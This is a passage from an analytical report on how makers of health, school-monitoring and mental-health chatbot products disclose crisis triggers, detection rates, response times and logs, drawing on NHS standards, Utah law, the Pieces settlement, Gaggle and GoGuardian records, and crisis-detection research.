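England's health service relies on two standards for managing the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to the software's makers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that deploy it. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management, and to produce a clinical safety case and a hazard log. The safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the software is safe enough for its intended use.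 The hazard log lists each way the software could contribute to harm, with the causes, the measures against it and a rating of the remaining risk.

Suppose a company sells software that sorts doctors' referral letters into urgent and routine. One hazard is that it labels a letter about suspected cancer as routine because the scanned copy was hard to read. The company rates the harm as major and the likelihood as medium, which gives a risk of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. It then adds a control requiring a member of staff to read every letter labelled routine within two working days. That lowers the likelihood to very low and the risk to 2.

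Someone at the hospital has to read the letters, and the company cannot guarantee that anyone will. DCB0160 addresses this by requiring the hospital to assess the hazards in its own setting. The company must give the hospital its safety case and hazard log, and the hospital adds local hazards, such as a department with nobody to read letters over Christmas. An auditor could then check the control by comparing the dates letters arrived with the dates somebody read them.

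This format suits safety protocols well because it links a known weakness to a specific action and a responsible person, which none of the companion services' pages do. The format's weakness is its ratings, because a rating such as "very low" is usually a group's judgement in a meeting, and neither standard requires a measured error rate. In addition, the clinical safety officer may work for the company whose product is being assessed, and NHS England does not approve each safety case.

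Neither standard requires publication, so the main readers are the maker and the organisations that use the software. Anyone can ask an NHS hospital for its copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but the hospital can withhold commercially sensitive parts.

### Utah's legal defence for mental health chatbots

The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a reason to write a detailed protocol but does not require one. The law applies to AI chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. It bans some uses of personal information and requires the chatbot to disclose that it is not human.

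Utah law gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a defense against certain legal claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*. To use it, a supplier must have written a policy, filed it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection and been following it at the time of the alleged violation. The supplier must also have kept records of how it developed the chatbot, including the training data and the underlying models.

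The policy must state or describe:

- the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and how the supplier makes sure that users understand them;
- how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot, and how the supplier follows clinical best practice;
- how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, so that it poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would;
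- the harmful interactions that the supplier can reasonably foresee, what it does to prevent them, and how users can report them;
- how it assesses the risk that users will harm themselves or others, and how it responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
- how it arranges regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy, by internal or external auditors;
- how it gives users' mental health priority over engagement and profit, prevents discrimination, and protects privacy.

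This is a much fuller list than California's "details on the protocol", and the comparison with a licensed therapist sets an unusually high standard. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a chatbot meets that standard. A supplier would need to know how often harm occurs in ordinary therapy among similar patients before it could show that its chatbot does no worse.

Outsiders cannot count on reading the policy. The filing provisions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, require the supplier to send the division its name and address, the chatbot's name, the policy and a fee, but do not require the supplier or the division to publish anything. An outsider could request the policy under Utah's public records law, but the supplier may ask the state to keep parts of it confidential. The supplier does not have to send the division the documentation on training data and models.

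Filing revisions is also optional, so the state's copy may be older than the policy the supplier now follows. A careful supplier would file each revision anyway, because its defence depends on the filed version.

The defence rewards suppliers whose policy covers every heading, but it may also have the unintended effect of encouraging them to leave out numbers. A supplier that promises to respond to a crisis within 60 seconds loses the defence if it takes 90, while one that promises to respond "promptly" can argue in court about what that means. The division could counter this by requiring a time limit or an error rate under the relevant headings.

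### What regulators obtained from Pieces and from Medicare's contractors

The company Pieces, which settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. These are the same figure, and a hospital could not tell how critical errors differed from severe ones. The attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate, but the settlement did not establish the true rate.

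If the rate of less than one severe error per 100,000 applied to summaries, then to be 95% confident of that rate, an auditor would have needed to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so the rate implied fewer than about 54 severe errors in all of them. If the rate applied to sentences instead, and a summary had 20 of them, it would allow one severe error in every 5,000 summaries.

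Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the duty to explain advertised figures or have an auditor substantiate them. The settlement also requires Pieces to give its customers documents about the kinds of data behind its models, the product's intended use, its known limitations and the risks to patients. Customers must also get enough information to monitor the product for inaccurate output. These disclosures are probably more useful to a hospital than a corrected advertisement, since they cover situations in which the product is likely to fail.

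Texas imposed no financial penalty on Pieces, although the law allowed up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end the company's five-year obligations after one year on request.

Regulators sometimes hold useful records they do not publish. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records from this pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, without announcing it.

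In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of those may have needed only an extra document, so the reversals were not necessarily all software errors. The figures are still more informative about the product than most suppliers' own disclosures, and they exist only because someone logged both the AI's decision and the human one.

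### A test of five therapy apps

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) announced the first research from its new Youth AI Safety Institute. The researchers worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to conduct more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. The exchanges covered 13 conditions that affect young people, including anxiety, eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal thoughts.

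Wysa, one of the most popular therapy apps that teenagers can download themselves, was rated "unacceptable". It failed to recognise signs of psychiatric emergencies, responded to obsessive-compulsive disorder in ways that can worsen the condition, and had no human oversight to catch its mistakes.

Two apps that schools provide, Alongside and Sonar, did much better. When testers simulated a crisis, both had a trained person on the phone with the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. That time runs from the user's message to a conversation with a responsible adult, and none of the companion services reports an equivalent figure.

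The announcement gives no detection rates and does not state how many crises the testers simulated or at what times of day, so 15 minutes may not be typical of a Sunday night. The institute receives money from the AI industry, including the makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has complete editorial independence. Another organisation could easily repeat the timing test, which matters more than who paid for the first one.

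The remaining apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from the app stores during the test. According to Common Sense Media, they gave users no warning or referral to other care, and more than 3 million people lost their support. The institute found serious shortcomings in both apps but did not rate them because people could no longer download them. A supplier's account of its crisis response should therefore include what happens to users and their data if the service closes.

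### The disclosures compared

The table uses the same columns as the one for companion products, but it compares types of document rather than companies. For a sepsis alert, the trigger is the score or pattern that sets off a warning. "Yes" means the document normally has a place for the information, though a supplier may still fill it in badly.

| Disclosure and its main readers | Trigger definitions | Detection rates | Latencies | Blind spots | Logs | Version date |
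| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTI-1 source attributes, until 28 December 2026 (staff whom the hospital selects) | Partly: type of output and intended use | Partly: outside results may be "unavailable" | No | Yes | No | No |
| FDA summary (anyone) | Partly: intended use and description | Partly: many summaries have none | Rarely | Partly | No | Date of authorisation only |
| Coalition for Health AI model card (buyers, or anyone if the developer publishes it) | Partly: intended use and output | Yes, but the developer chooses the metrics | No | Yes | No | Yes |
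| English safety case and hazard log (the maker and the organisations that use the software) | Partly: causes of each hazard | No: ratings of likelihood | Only if delay is a listed hazard | Yes, with a control for each | Partly: a log of safety incidents | Yes |
| Utah policy (the state) | Partly: how the supplier assesses risk | No | No: "real time" | Yes: limitations and foreseeable harms | No | Partly: filing revisions is optional |
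| Pieces' disclosures under the settlement (customers and readers of its advertisements) | No | Partly: meaning and calculation of advertised error rates | No | Yes | No | No |

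## What school AI products disclose to districts and parents

Schools use two kinds of AI product that may have to respond to a pupil in danger. The first is monitoring software, which scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices, and alerts staff to signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. Well-known American examples are Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Securly and Lightspeed Alert. The second is the tutor or chatbot built for classrooms, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. Pupils use these for schoolwork, but may also tell them something that an adult at the school ought to know.

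Gaggle and GoGuardian publish more about their alerts than most companion services do, but the material described below doesn't include the error rate a buyer might expect from a company that sells detection. Districts can calculate part of that rate from their own records, and journalists have obtained those records in a few places.

### What the monitoring companies publish

Gaggle's software passes possible problems to the company's reviewers, who decide whether to tell the school. In a product sheet about web searches, Gaggle (2023) lists three outcomes. A search related to the curriculum needs no action, "questionable content" leads to an email, and a "possible student situation" leads to an immediate phone call to the district's emergency contacts. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger, the company asks the police to check on the child,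 according to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*. A district can learn from these two pages what follows each level of alert, but the choice between an email and a phone call depends on a reviewer's view of whether a threat is imminent.

Gaggle puts its response time for the most serious cases at "around 15 minutes", which is hard to interpret without knowing when the timing starts and stops. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) reports that in the 2024–25 school year the company's software analysed nearly 6.9 billion items, people reviewed more than 8.7 million of them, and districts received 482,203 incidents. Reviewers passed on roughly one incident for every 18 items they read. This ratio is a fair indication of how much work they save schools, but it doesn't show how many of the incidents were real, or how many pupils in danger were missed because their items were among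 the billions nobody read.

GoGuardian defines its triggers more fully. Its *Alert Phases* divides Beacon's alerts about self-harm and suicide into five categories: active planning, suicidal thoughts, self-harm, looking for help, and research such as a class assignment. Only active planning alerts can go to GoGuardian's review team, and only if the district has bought the 24/7 service. The other four go straight to school staff. Districts can switch off those notifications and can also set a sensitivity level for each type of risk. Two districts could therefore use the same product with quite different protocols, so a parent needs to know the district's settings as well as the company's definitions.

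GoGuardian makes its most precise claim about speed in a sales sheet, *Proactive AI Detection for Student Well-being* (2026). According to the sheet, its reviewers take an average of less than three and a half minutes to "receive, review, and engage with" the district's list of contacts. This is more specific than "promptly", but a footnote attributes the figure to an internal analysis from August 2020. The measured time also ends when a reviewer starts trying to reach the contacts, which may be well before anyone answers.

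The same sheet reports more than 122,000 active planning alerts in 2025, of which GoGuardian escalated more than 7,000. Many of the other 115,000 came from districts without the 24/7 service, so they weren't necessarily false alarms. GoGuardian also claims to have prevented physical harm to 18,623 students since March 2020, a number it calls an estimate on other pages. To check the figure, an auditor would need to know what would have happened to each student without the alert, and the company doesn't explain how it worked that out.

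For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), researchers in San Diego read the websites of 14 monitoring companies, including Securly and Lightspeed, in the first half of 2024. They recorded that Lightspeed had a team of people to review alerts and that Securly did not. Securly offered wellness or risk scores for each pupil, and prompts that ask pupils to think again before sending a message that looks like harassment. Thirteen of the 14 companies did not publish their prices.

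It is hard to tell from public pages even whether a product has human review. The San Diego researchers listed Gaggle among the eight companies without it, although Gaggle's 2023 sheet already described its review team. Gaggle now claims in *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* that "only Gaggle has human review for every alert." In its comparison of rivals, GoGuardian credits Securly, Lightspeed and Gaggle with human review and phone calls. The researchers probably made a mistake about Gaggle. If two trained coders can get this wrong after reading every website, so could a school administrator comparing products in an afternoon.

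### What a district can download

A district that pays for Beacon's 24/7 service can obtain figures that GoGuardian does not publish. GoGuardian's *Beacon Dashboard Overview* describes a table, available as a spreadsheet, that shows the outcome of each alert the software classed as active planning: whether reviewers reached a contact, failed to reach anyone, or decided the alert belonged in a different category. The review team did not read alerts that arrived outside the scheduled coverage hours or phone the school about them.

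Suppose a district downloads a term's figures and finds 60 such alerts. Reviewers reached a contact about 24, failed to reach anyone about 6 and reclassified 20. The other 10 arrived outside coverage hours. Reviewers therefore disagreed with the software on 20 of the 50 alerts they read, or 40%. They also failed to reach anyone in 6 of their 30 escalations, or 20%, which the district could perhaps fix by adding names to its contact list. A pupil whom a reviewer moves from "active planning" to "suicidal thoughts" still needs help, so the 40% is not quite a false alarm rate. A district could still ask for both percentages every term, and the company could publish them for all its customers without identifying any child.

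GoGuardian describes its escalation paths as "fully auditable" because the system logs which staff it notified, when they acknowledged the alert and what they did. Staff can save each alert as a PDF. Some other monitoring companies keep similar records. Blocksi's *AI Flagged Issues* help page, for example, describes a filter that separates flags a human reviewer confirmed from flags a reviewer changed, so a customer could count how many times reviewers corrected the software.

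These logs are better than any that companion services describe. But like any log of flagged cases, they omit the pupils the software missed. An outside auditor would need the district's permission, or a right of access in its contract, to see them.

### What public records have shown

In March 2025 the Seattle Times and the Associated Press published an investigation of Gaggle in Vancouver, Washington. In *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, Bryan and Lurye (2025) explain that reporters had asked the district what type of content the software flagged. Officials sent records with links to the screenshots that Gaggle saves for each alert, not realising that anyone with a link could open them. This gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents in which pupils wrote about depression, bullying and heartbreak.

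More than 1,000 of the documents the software flagged concerned suicide, and almost 800 concerned violent threats. In one year it issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, roughly 10% of the district's enrolment. Many alerts were serious, but others concerned an essay about consent or a short story with a mildly violent scene. The reporters gave no overall share of false alarms, and school officials said they did not track how well the technology worked. Vancouver was paying $328,036 for three years of the service, about the cost of one extra counsellor.

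Gaggle responded by requiring a login to view screenshots more than 72 hours old, a change it said it had already been preparing. Newer screenshots stay open without a login so that emergency contacts, who often receive alerts on their phones at night, can act quickly. This reason has some merit, because a forgotten password at 2 a.m. could delay help for a pupil. But the company is accepting some risk to every flagged pupil's privacy in exchange for speed in urgent cases, and parents would have had no way of knowing that.

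The most useful error figure comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where the AP obtained data on the district's alerts through a public records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The AP could calculate this only because the district had recorded its staff's decisions about the incidents. Lurye notes that monitoring companies do not disclose their false alarm rates, so the public can learn them only where schools track the data.

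Gaggle claims that reviewers check everything before a school hears of it. If so, these false alarms remained after human review. The positive predictive value was a little over a third. Epic's sepsis model did worse in Michigan, where about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Some false alarms are unavoidable when the danger is rare. The comparison is rough because a sepsis diagnosis is a firmer standard than a school official's opinion. An official may dismiss a worrying message too quickly, or count a sad but harmless poem as worth the alert. Gaggle's figure may also combine results from different settings, because the district changed the software at some point to reduce false alerts after it wrongly flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity.

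Gaggle may have been an improvement on what Lawrence had before. In the first weeks of the new system, when alerts were inundating staff, the Lawrence Journal-World reported that the district's older keyword filter had produced 546,572 detections over the same period. District officials have said that the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Both claims are compatible with the two-thirds figure. A school might reasonably accept two wasted conversations for each useful one if the wasted ones do little harm.

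In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made to classmates, and she spent a night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the AP that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". Lurye's article contains no reply from him to the Lawrence figures.

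In Polk County, Florida, officers told public school board meetings that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. That figure counts what adults did in response to the alerts, so it doesn't measure how many alerts were correct. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the AP that many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic. An auditor would need to know how the pupils fared afterwards to judge whether one hospitalisation for every seven alerts was a good result.

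Other groups have used records laws in the same way. EFF, the digital rights group that obtained the Medicare records, filed dozens of requests about GoGuardian and analysed tens of thousands of results. It found that false positives far outnumbered correct judgements about whether websites were harmful. This result concerns web content and should not be applied to Beacon's suicide alerts. The Knight Institute's *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is part of a lawsuit seeking a Texas district's records on how it monitors pupils.

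### What has happened in Lawrence since

According to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved*, student journalists in Lawrence tested what Gaggle flagged and found significant problems. One of them learned on her last day of school that the software had flagged something she wrote four years earlier. A company that reports an average response time would have to decide whether to measure the response to that alert from when she wrote the piece or from when the software scanned it.

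Nine current and former pupils sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. During the case, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing it. Its lawyers then argued that the switch should end the lawsuit. Dunn reports in *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* that the judge rejected this argument because the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered" the behaviour the pupils were challenging.

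In October 2025 pupils requested the contracts, costs and messages behind the switch. The district estimated that the request could involve about 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process. It had produced nothing by April 2026, when the judge ruled that it had broken the state's open records law, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. That summer the judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees. A jury trial is set for January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026).

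The two-thirds figure therefore describes software that Lawrence no longer uses. A parent who wants the equivalent figure for ManagedMethods would have to file another records request, and a federal judge had to enforce the last one.

### England's standards for classroom AI

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges in England. The standards are mainly for suppliers and cover 13 subjects, from filtering to manipulation. Many apply only to products that pupils use themselves.

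On filtering, a product must "effectively and reliably" prevent pupils from reaching or generating harmful content. It should do so throughout a long conversation, in several languages, and when pupils misspell words. On monitoring, it should record prompts and responses, alert a local supervisor when a pupil tries to reach harmful material or discloses something worrying, and produce reports that non-experts can understand.

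The supplier must also ask for the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, and confirm them before switching the product on. High-risk alerts should then reach that person "within an agreed timescale". Confirming the details prevents alerts from going to someone who has left the school, and agreeing a timescale lets the school set a specific limit, such as 15 minutes.

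The section on mental health lists signs that products should detect. These include mentions of suicide, self-harm or mental health conditions, and patterns such as sudden increases in requests for help, spikes in use at night, and repeated refusal to end a session. Responses should be tiered, from a link to a support page up to a flag for the safeguarding lead. The standards expect suppliers to maintain and publish a mental health crisis protocol but, as in California, do not list what it must contain. They also do not specify which signs belong in which tier.

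Under the standards, suppliers should complete "sufficient testing" with a realistic range of users before releasing a product, and test again when the product or its underlying model changes. Retesting after a model change is valuable because a classroom tutor may behave differently after an update that its supplier did not make. But the standards do not require suppliers to publish results, and they set no pass mark or minimum number of test cases, so a supplier could claim sufficient testing after 50 scripted conversations or 50,000.

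Suppliers declare their own compliance. The department makes them responsible for assurance, even where a standard depends on the company that built the underlying model, and names no body to check them. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, described the 2025 version as non-statutory. However, *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools 2026* (2026) cites statutory guidance that obliges schools themselves to have appropriate filtering and monitoring and to "regularly review their effectiveness". In effect, England leaves the checking to the school, which may have only one busy deputy head to do it. The deputy head could at least run a few seeded tests from a pupil account and see whether the alerts arrive.

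The declarations vary. *Purple Mash AI*, from the primary-school software company 2Simple, marks its product "Aligned" on filtering and on monitoring. It supports the monitoring rating by citing "detailed logging, real-time notifications, and teacher oversight". The filtering entry names the underlying model, ChatGPT-5, whereas most companion services don't name theirs. A school can't tell from either entry how often the filter fails or how quickly the "real-time" notifications arrive.

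Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* is more helpful to a buyer. For each of the 13 standards, the tutoring company describes a strong and a weak supplier answer, then gives the answer for its own AI tutor, Skye. A school could put the same questions to other suppliers, keeping in mind that the company wrote both the criteria for judging answers and Skye's answers.

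Oak National Academy's *AI in education* claims that Aila, Oak's lesson-planning tool for teachers, goes beyond the Department for Education's standards. The department applies its filtering and monitoring standards only to products for learners. Exceeding the standards is commendable, but a tool for teachers offers little guidance on how an AI tutor should respond to a distressed child.

Even a supplier that logged every flag and published the total would need to break it down by type, because most of the flagged chats in a school's monthly report would be attempts to get the AI to do schoolwork. Education Week (2026) reported that 95% of the pupil queries that AI tools deflected on school networks and devices were of this kind. Another 2% of the interactions identified as inappropriate related to games, and a little less than 1% dealt with sexual content.

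### Privacy badges in the United States

American districts often look for a certification when they choose software. The footer of Gaggle's website displays several, including a badge from iKeepSafe for compliance with FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of pupils' records, and a data privacy badge from TrustEd Apps dated October 2023. Under these schemes, unlike the English standards, an outside organisation reviews the product or its policies. But the reviews cover how a company handles data, so a monitoring product could earn both badges even if it failed to detect pupils in danger.

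The badges may not show that a product protects privacy either. Gaggle's TrustEd Apps badge predates the Vancouver investigation, in which reporters opened pupils' most personal writing through links that required no password. A district would have to read the certification criteria to know whether the reviewers missed the links or the certification did not cover them.

Common Sense Media's timed crisis tests of Alongside and Sonar are closer to what a school needs. England could combine such tests with its own standards. The Department for Education already expects products to detect crises and send alerts within an agreed time, so an outside tester would know what to check.

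### The three sectors compared

The table uses the same columns as those for companion and health products.

| Disclosure and its main readers | Trigger definitions | Detection rates | Latencies | Blind spots | Logs | Version date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaggle's public pages (anyone) | Partly: three levels of response | No: totals only | Partly: "around 15 minutes" | No | Partly: a dashboard of alerts | No |
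| GoGuardian's public pages (anyone) | Yes: five categories for self-harm and suicide | No | Partly: an average from 2020 | Partly: alerts outside coverage hours go unreviewed | Yes: describes what staff can see and export | Partly: dates of pages |
| Beacon 24/7 dashboard (the district) | Yes | Partly: how often reviewers reclassified alerts | Partly: time stamps on alerts | Partly: counts of unreviewed alerts | Yes | No |
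| Public records from Vancouver and Lawrence (anyone, through the press) | Partly: examples of flagged writing | Partly: share of alerts judged non-issues | No | No | Partly: screenshots and alert data | No |
| English standards (what suppliers should provide) | Partly: signs of distress | No | Partly: "an agreed timescale" | No | Yes: prompts and responses | No |
| Purple Mash AI's entries on filtering and monitoring (schools) | No | No | No: "real-time" | No | Partly: "detailed logging" | Partly: names the underlying model |
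| Gaggle's privacy badges (buyers) | No | No | No | No | No | Partly: one badge has a date |

Schools have better logs than the other two sectors, and GoGuardian defines its triggers more clearly than any companion service does. Only health products have published tests of how many real cases a system caught, because hospital records usually show the ones it missed. Companion services publish the least, but anyone with an account can test them, whereas a parent can't sign up for Gaggle to see what it flags. Parents can best find the error rate of a school's monitoring software through a public records request, which isn't an option with Replika. The request only works if the district recorded what happened after each alert, so a district that wants to be able to answer parents should start by recording whether each alert was real.

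## Trigger taxonomies: what sets off a response

Two companies could each report that their chatbot detects 90% of users at risk of suicide but define "at risk" differently. Suppose that in one month each chatbot talks to 100 users who state a plan or intention to end their lives, and to 400 who say only that they wish they were dead. The first company counts only the 100 as at risk, and its chatbot flags 90 of them. The second counts all 500, and its chatbot flags 450. If the first chatbot flagged none of the 400, it detected only 18% of the users at risk under the second company's definition. Both published figures are true, but a school that compared them would think the products equally good.

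Definitions can also vary within one document. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates for users and messages. The user estimate covers "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the message estimate also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies. An auditor who saw a rate fall from one year to the next would need to compare both years' definitions before concluding that anything had improved.

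### What a usable taxonomy contains

A usable taxonomy has categories, severity levels and responses, along with rules for what each category includes and excludes, borderline examples, and a figure for how often trained people agree when they apply it. An invented entry for one severity level might read like this:

> Level 2 covers thoughts of suicide with no stated plan or intention. It includes the user's own thoughts from the past month and stories that could be about the user, but excludes song lyrics and thoughts that ended more than a month ago. For example, "Everyone would be better off without me" counts, but "This exam will be the death of me" does not. The app shows helplines at once, and a reviewer reads the conversation within two hours. Two clinicians labelled 200 real messages and agreed on 171.

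The definition of a trigger determines who counts as a case. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) presents 600 Reddit posts that mental health professionals labelled for testing crisis detectors. The labels cover suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse, but only when the poster is describing their own experience. Anthropic's detection also covers users who want to help someone else, so if a detector built to Anthropic's definition were tested on this benchmark, the posts it flagged about a friend would count as false alarms. The child abuse category excludes harm by other minors, so it would be a poor guide for a school worried about what pupils do to one another.

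Byun and colleagues also label each crisis as ongoing or past. Of the 484 crisis labels in the test posts, 209 (43%) were for past events. Many of the posts come from support forums, so the share among chatbot users may be quite different. Still, a deployer that ignores past events could count far fewer cases than one that includes them.

About a tenth of the posts have more than one label. By contrast, the instructions in *Between Help and Harm* (2025), another study of crisis detection, require the AI model to choose a single category for each conversation. If a product worked that way, a teenager who described both abuse at home and suicidal thoughts might get the response to only one of them.

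A taxonomy also needs a rule for unclear messages. Byun and colleagues' annotators leave a post unlabelled unless it contains clear signs of a crisis. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a chatbot's replies against rules two clinicians finalised. If the program can't determine whether a crisis signal is present, it treats the signal as present. Either choice is defensible, since a test set needs clear cases and a safeguard should probably err towards caution. But the same message could be "no crisis" in one scheme and a crisis in the other.

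### Agreement between raters

A detection rate can't be precise if two trained people can't agree on which messages fit the definition it uses. Lyu and colleagues had two clinicians, both doctoral trainees on the research team, label 94 messages independently. They chose the same category for 81 (86%). Researchers often correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement. Chance agreement here would be about 33%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.79.

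The clinicians agreed less about severity. They chose the same level for 59 messages (63%) and were within one level of each other on 89. A one-level difference matters a great deal if the product alerts a parent at the top level and displays a banner at the level below. When the researchers replaced the agreed labels with the second clinician's, one of their measured error rates moved by 9.8 percentage points, although the software had not changed.

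Very high agreement between raters can mean the cases were easy. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), two clinicians sorted 1,800 simulated messages into crisis and non-crisis with a kappa of 0.99. Half the messages were about things like appointments, insurance and diet, which nobody is likely to mistake for a crisis. An auditor should ask for the level of agreement on borderline messages and the number of real cases among them.

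*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a reliability score of 0.77 among six clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations, and OpenAI reports that its experts agreed 71–77% of the time. Both figures measure agreement about the quality of the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether clinicians would agree on which users should set off a response.

Even with an agreed definition, what the software does can depend on how it applies the rules. Lyu and colleagues gave one AI model the same written rules in two arrangements. In one, the model judged each reply directly. In the other, it answered factual questions about the conversation and a separate program applied the rules. The outcomes matched in only 104 of 294 conversations. Direct judging marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis referral as needing one, but it raised fewer false crisis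 alarms (28% against 48%).

The researchers later revised the rules and reworded the factual questions. The share of replies the program blocked then rose from 6% to 16% on 500 borderline prompts that most filters in a panel had judged harmless. Of the 50 extra blocks, a net 6 came from the rule changes and the other 44 from the rewording. A deployer could therefore change what triggers a response by rewording the questions, without changing its published taxonomy.

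### A clinical scale mapped to product responses

A deployer can take its severity levels from an existing clinical scale. The *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* is a set of questions that clinicians ask about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Its primary-care version has six items and a response for each. The first five items cover increasingly serious kinds of suicidal thought, and the sixth covers behaviour. The last column below is an invented example of how a chat app for teenagers might respond.

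| Item | What the person reports | Response in primary care | Possible response in a chat app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A wish to be dead or not wake up | Mental health referral | Supportive reply and helplines |
| 2 | Thoughts of suicide, but no method, plan or intention | Mental health referral | Helplines, and human review within two hours |
| 3 | A method in mind, but no specific plan or intention | Mental health consultation; consider safety precautions | Helplines, and human review within 30 minutes |
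| 4 | Some intention to act, but no specific plan | Consultation and safety precautions | Immediate review and a call to a parent |
| 5 | An intention to act and at least part of a plan | Consultation and safety precautions | As for item 4, with emergency services if nobody answers |
| 6 | Preparation or an attempt | Consultation; safety precautions if within three months, otherwise consider them | As for item 5 if recent, otherwise as for item 3 |

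According to Columbia University, the most worrying answers are a "yes" to item 4 or 5 for the past month, or any suicidal behaviour in the past three months. It advises organisations to adapt the next steps to their own resources, so a deployer can reasonably choose its own. An auditor needs the deployer to write those steps down.

Citing the scale does not settle every definition, because researchers draw the line between passive and active ideation at different levels. *Love and Suicide*, a study that used the scale with patients, counts only the first level as passive and the other four as active. Byun and colleagues count levels 1 to 3 as passive. A company that promises to alert parents to "active suicidal ideation" could therefore cite a published paper to justify not alerting them about a child who has thought about suicide and considered a method. Byun and colleagues' definitions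 also overlap at level 3, since they include mentioning a method under active ideation. Companies could avoid the problem by giving the item numbers that trigger an alert.

### Where chat differs from an interview

A clinician who uses the Columbia scale asks direct questions that the patient answers yes or no, while a classifier has only what the user chose to write. A user who doesn't mention a plan hasn't answered "no" to item 5, so any level assigned from a chat is a minimum. *Emergency Room Validation of the Revised Suicide Trigger Scale (STS-3)* cites agreement of nearly 90% between raters who use the Columbia scale. That figure is for interviews, so a deployer can't cite it for software that reads messages.

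The 15-year-old in the opening example wrote that nobody would mind if she were gone. Her message might not reach item 1 on the Columbia scale, because she has not said that she wishes to be dead. Clinicians would still take it seriously. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists feeling like a burden and feeling disconnected from others among the implicit signs of risk. Byun and colleagues' annotators might leave her message unlabelled, while Lyu and colleagues' program could treat the uncertainty as a crisis. GoGuardian might class it as suicidal ideation, which goes to school staff but not to the company's night reviewers. Chatbots also tend to miss passive remarks like hers, so a taxonomy should include several as examples.

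Fiction and jokes need separate treatment. A deployer that excludes all fiction from its triggers will miss a pupil who writes about herself as a character, but one that includes all fiction will flag a lot of English homework. Jokes are harder to define because the same words can be a joke from one pupil and a warning from another, so examples that include some of the surrounding conversation are probably more useful than a rule.

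GoGuardian sensibly allows for searches that may not be about the user. Its help-seeking category includes pupils who search on behalf of a peer. Neither that category nor its research category generates alerts for activity on .edu or .gov websites, which should reduce false alarms from homework. Most such searches are still categorized, so a district can count them and decide whether they deserve attention.

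A taxonomy should also state how much of a user's history the system considers. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation. Two classifiers with identical definitions could flag different people if one reads a single message at a time and the other reads a month of chats. OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term problem. Its current work on this problem covers self-harm and harm to others.

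### What "evidence-based methods" could mean

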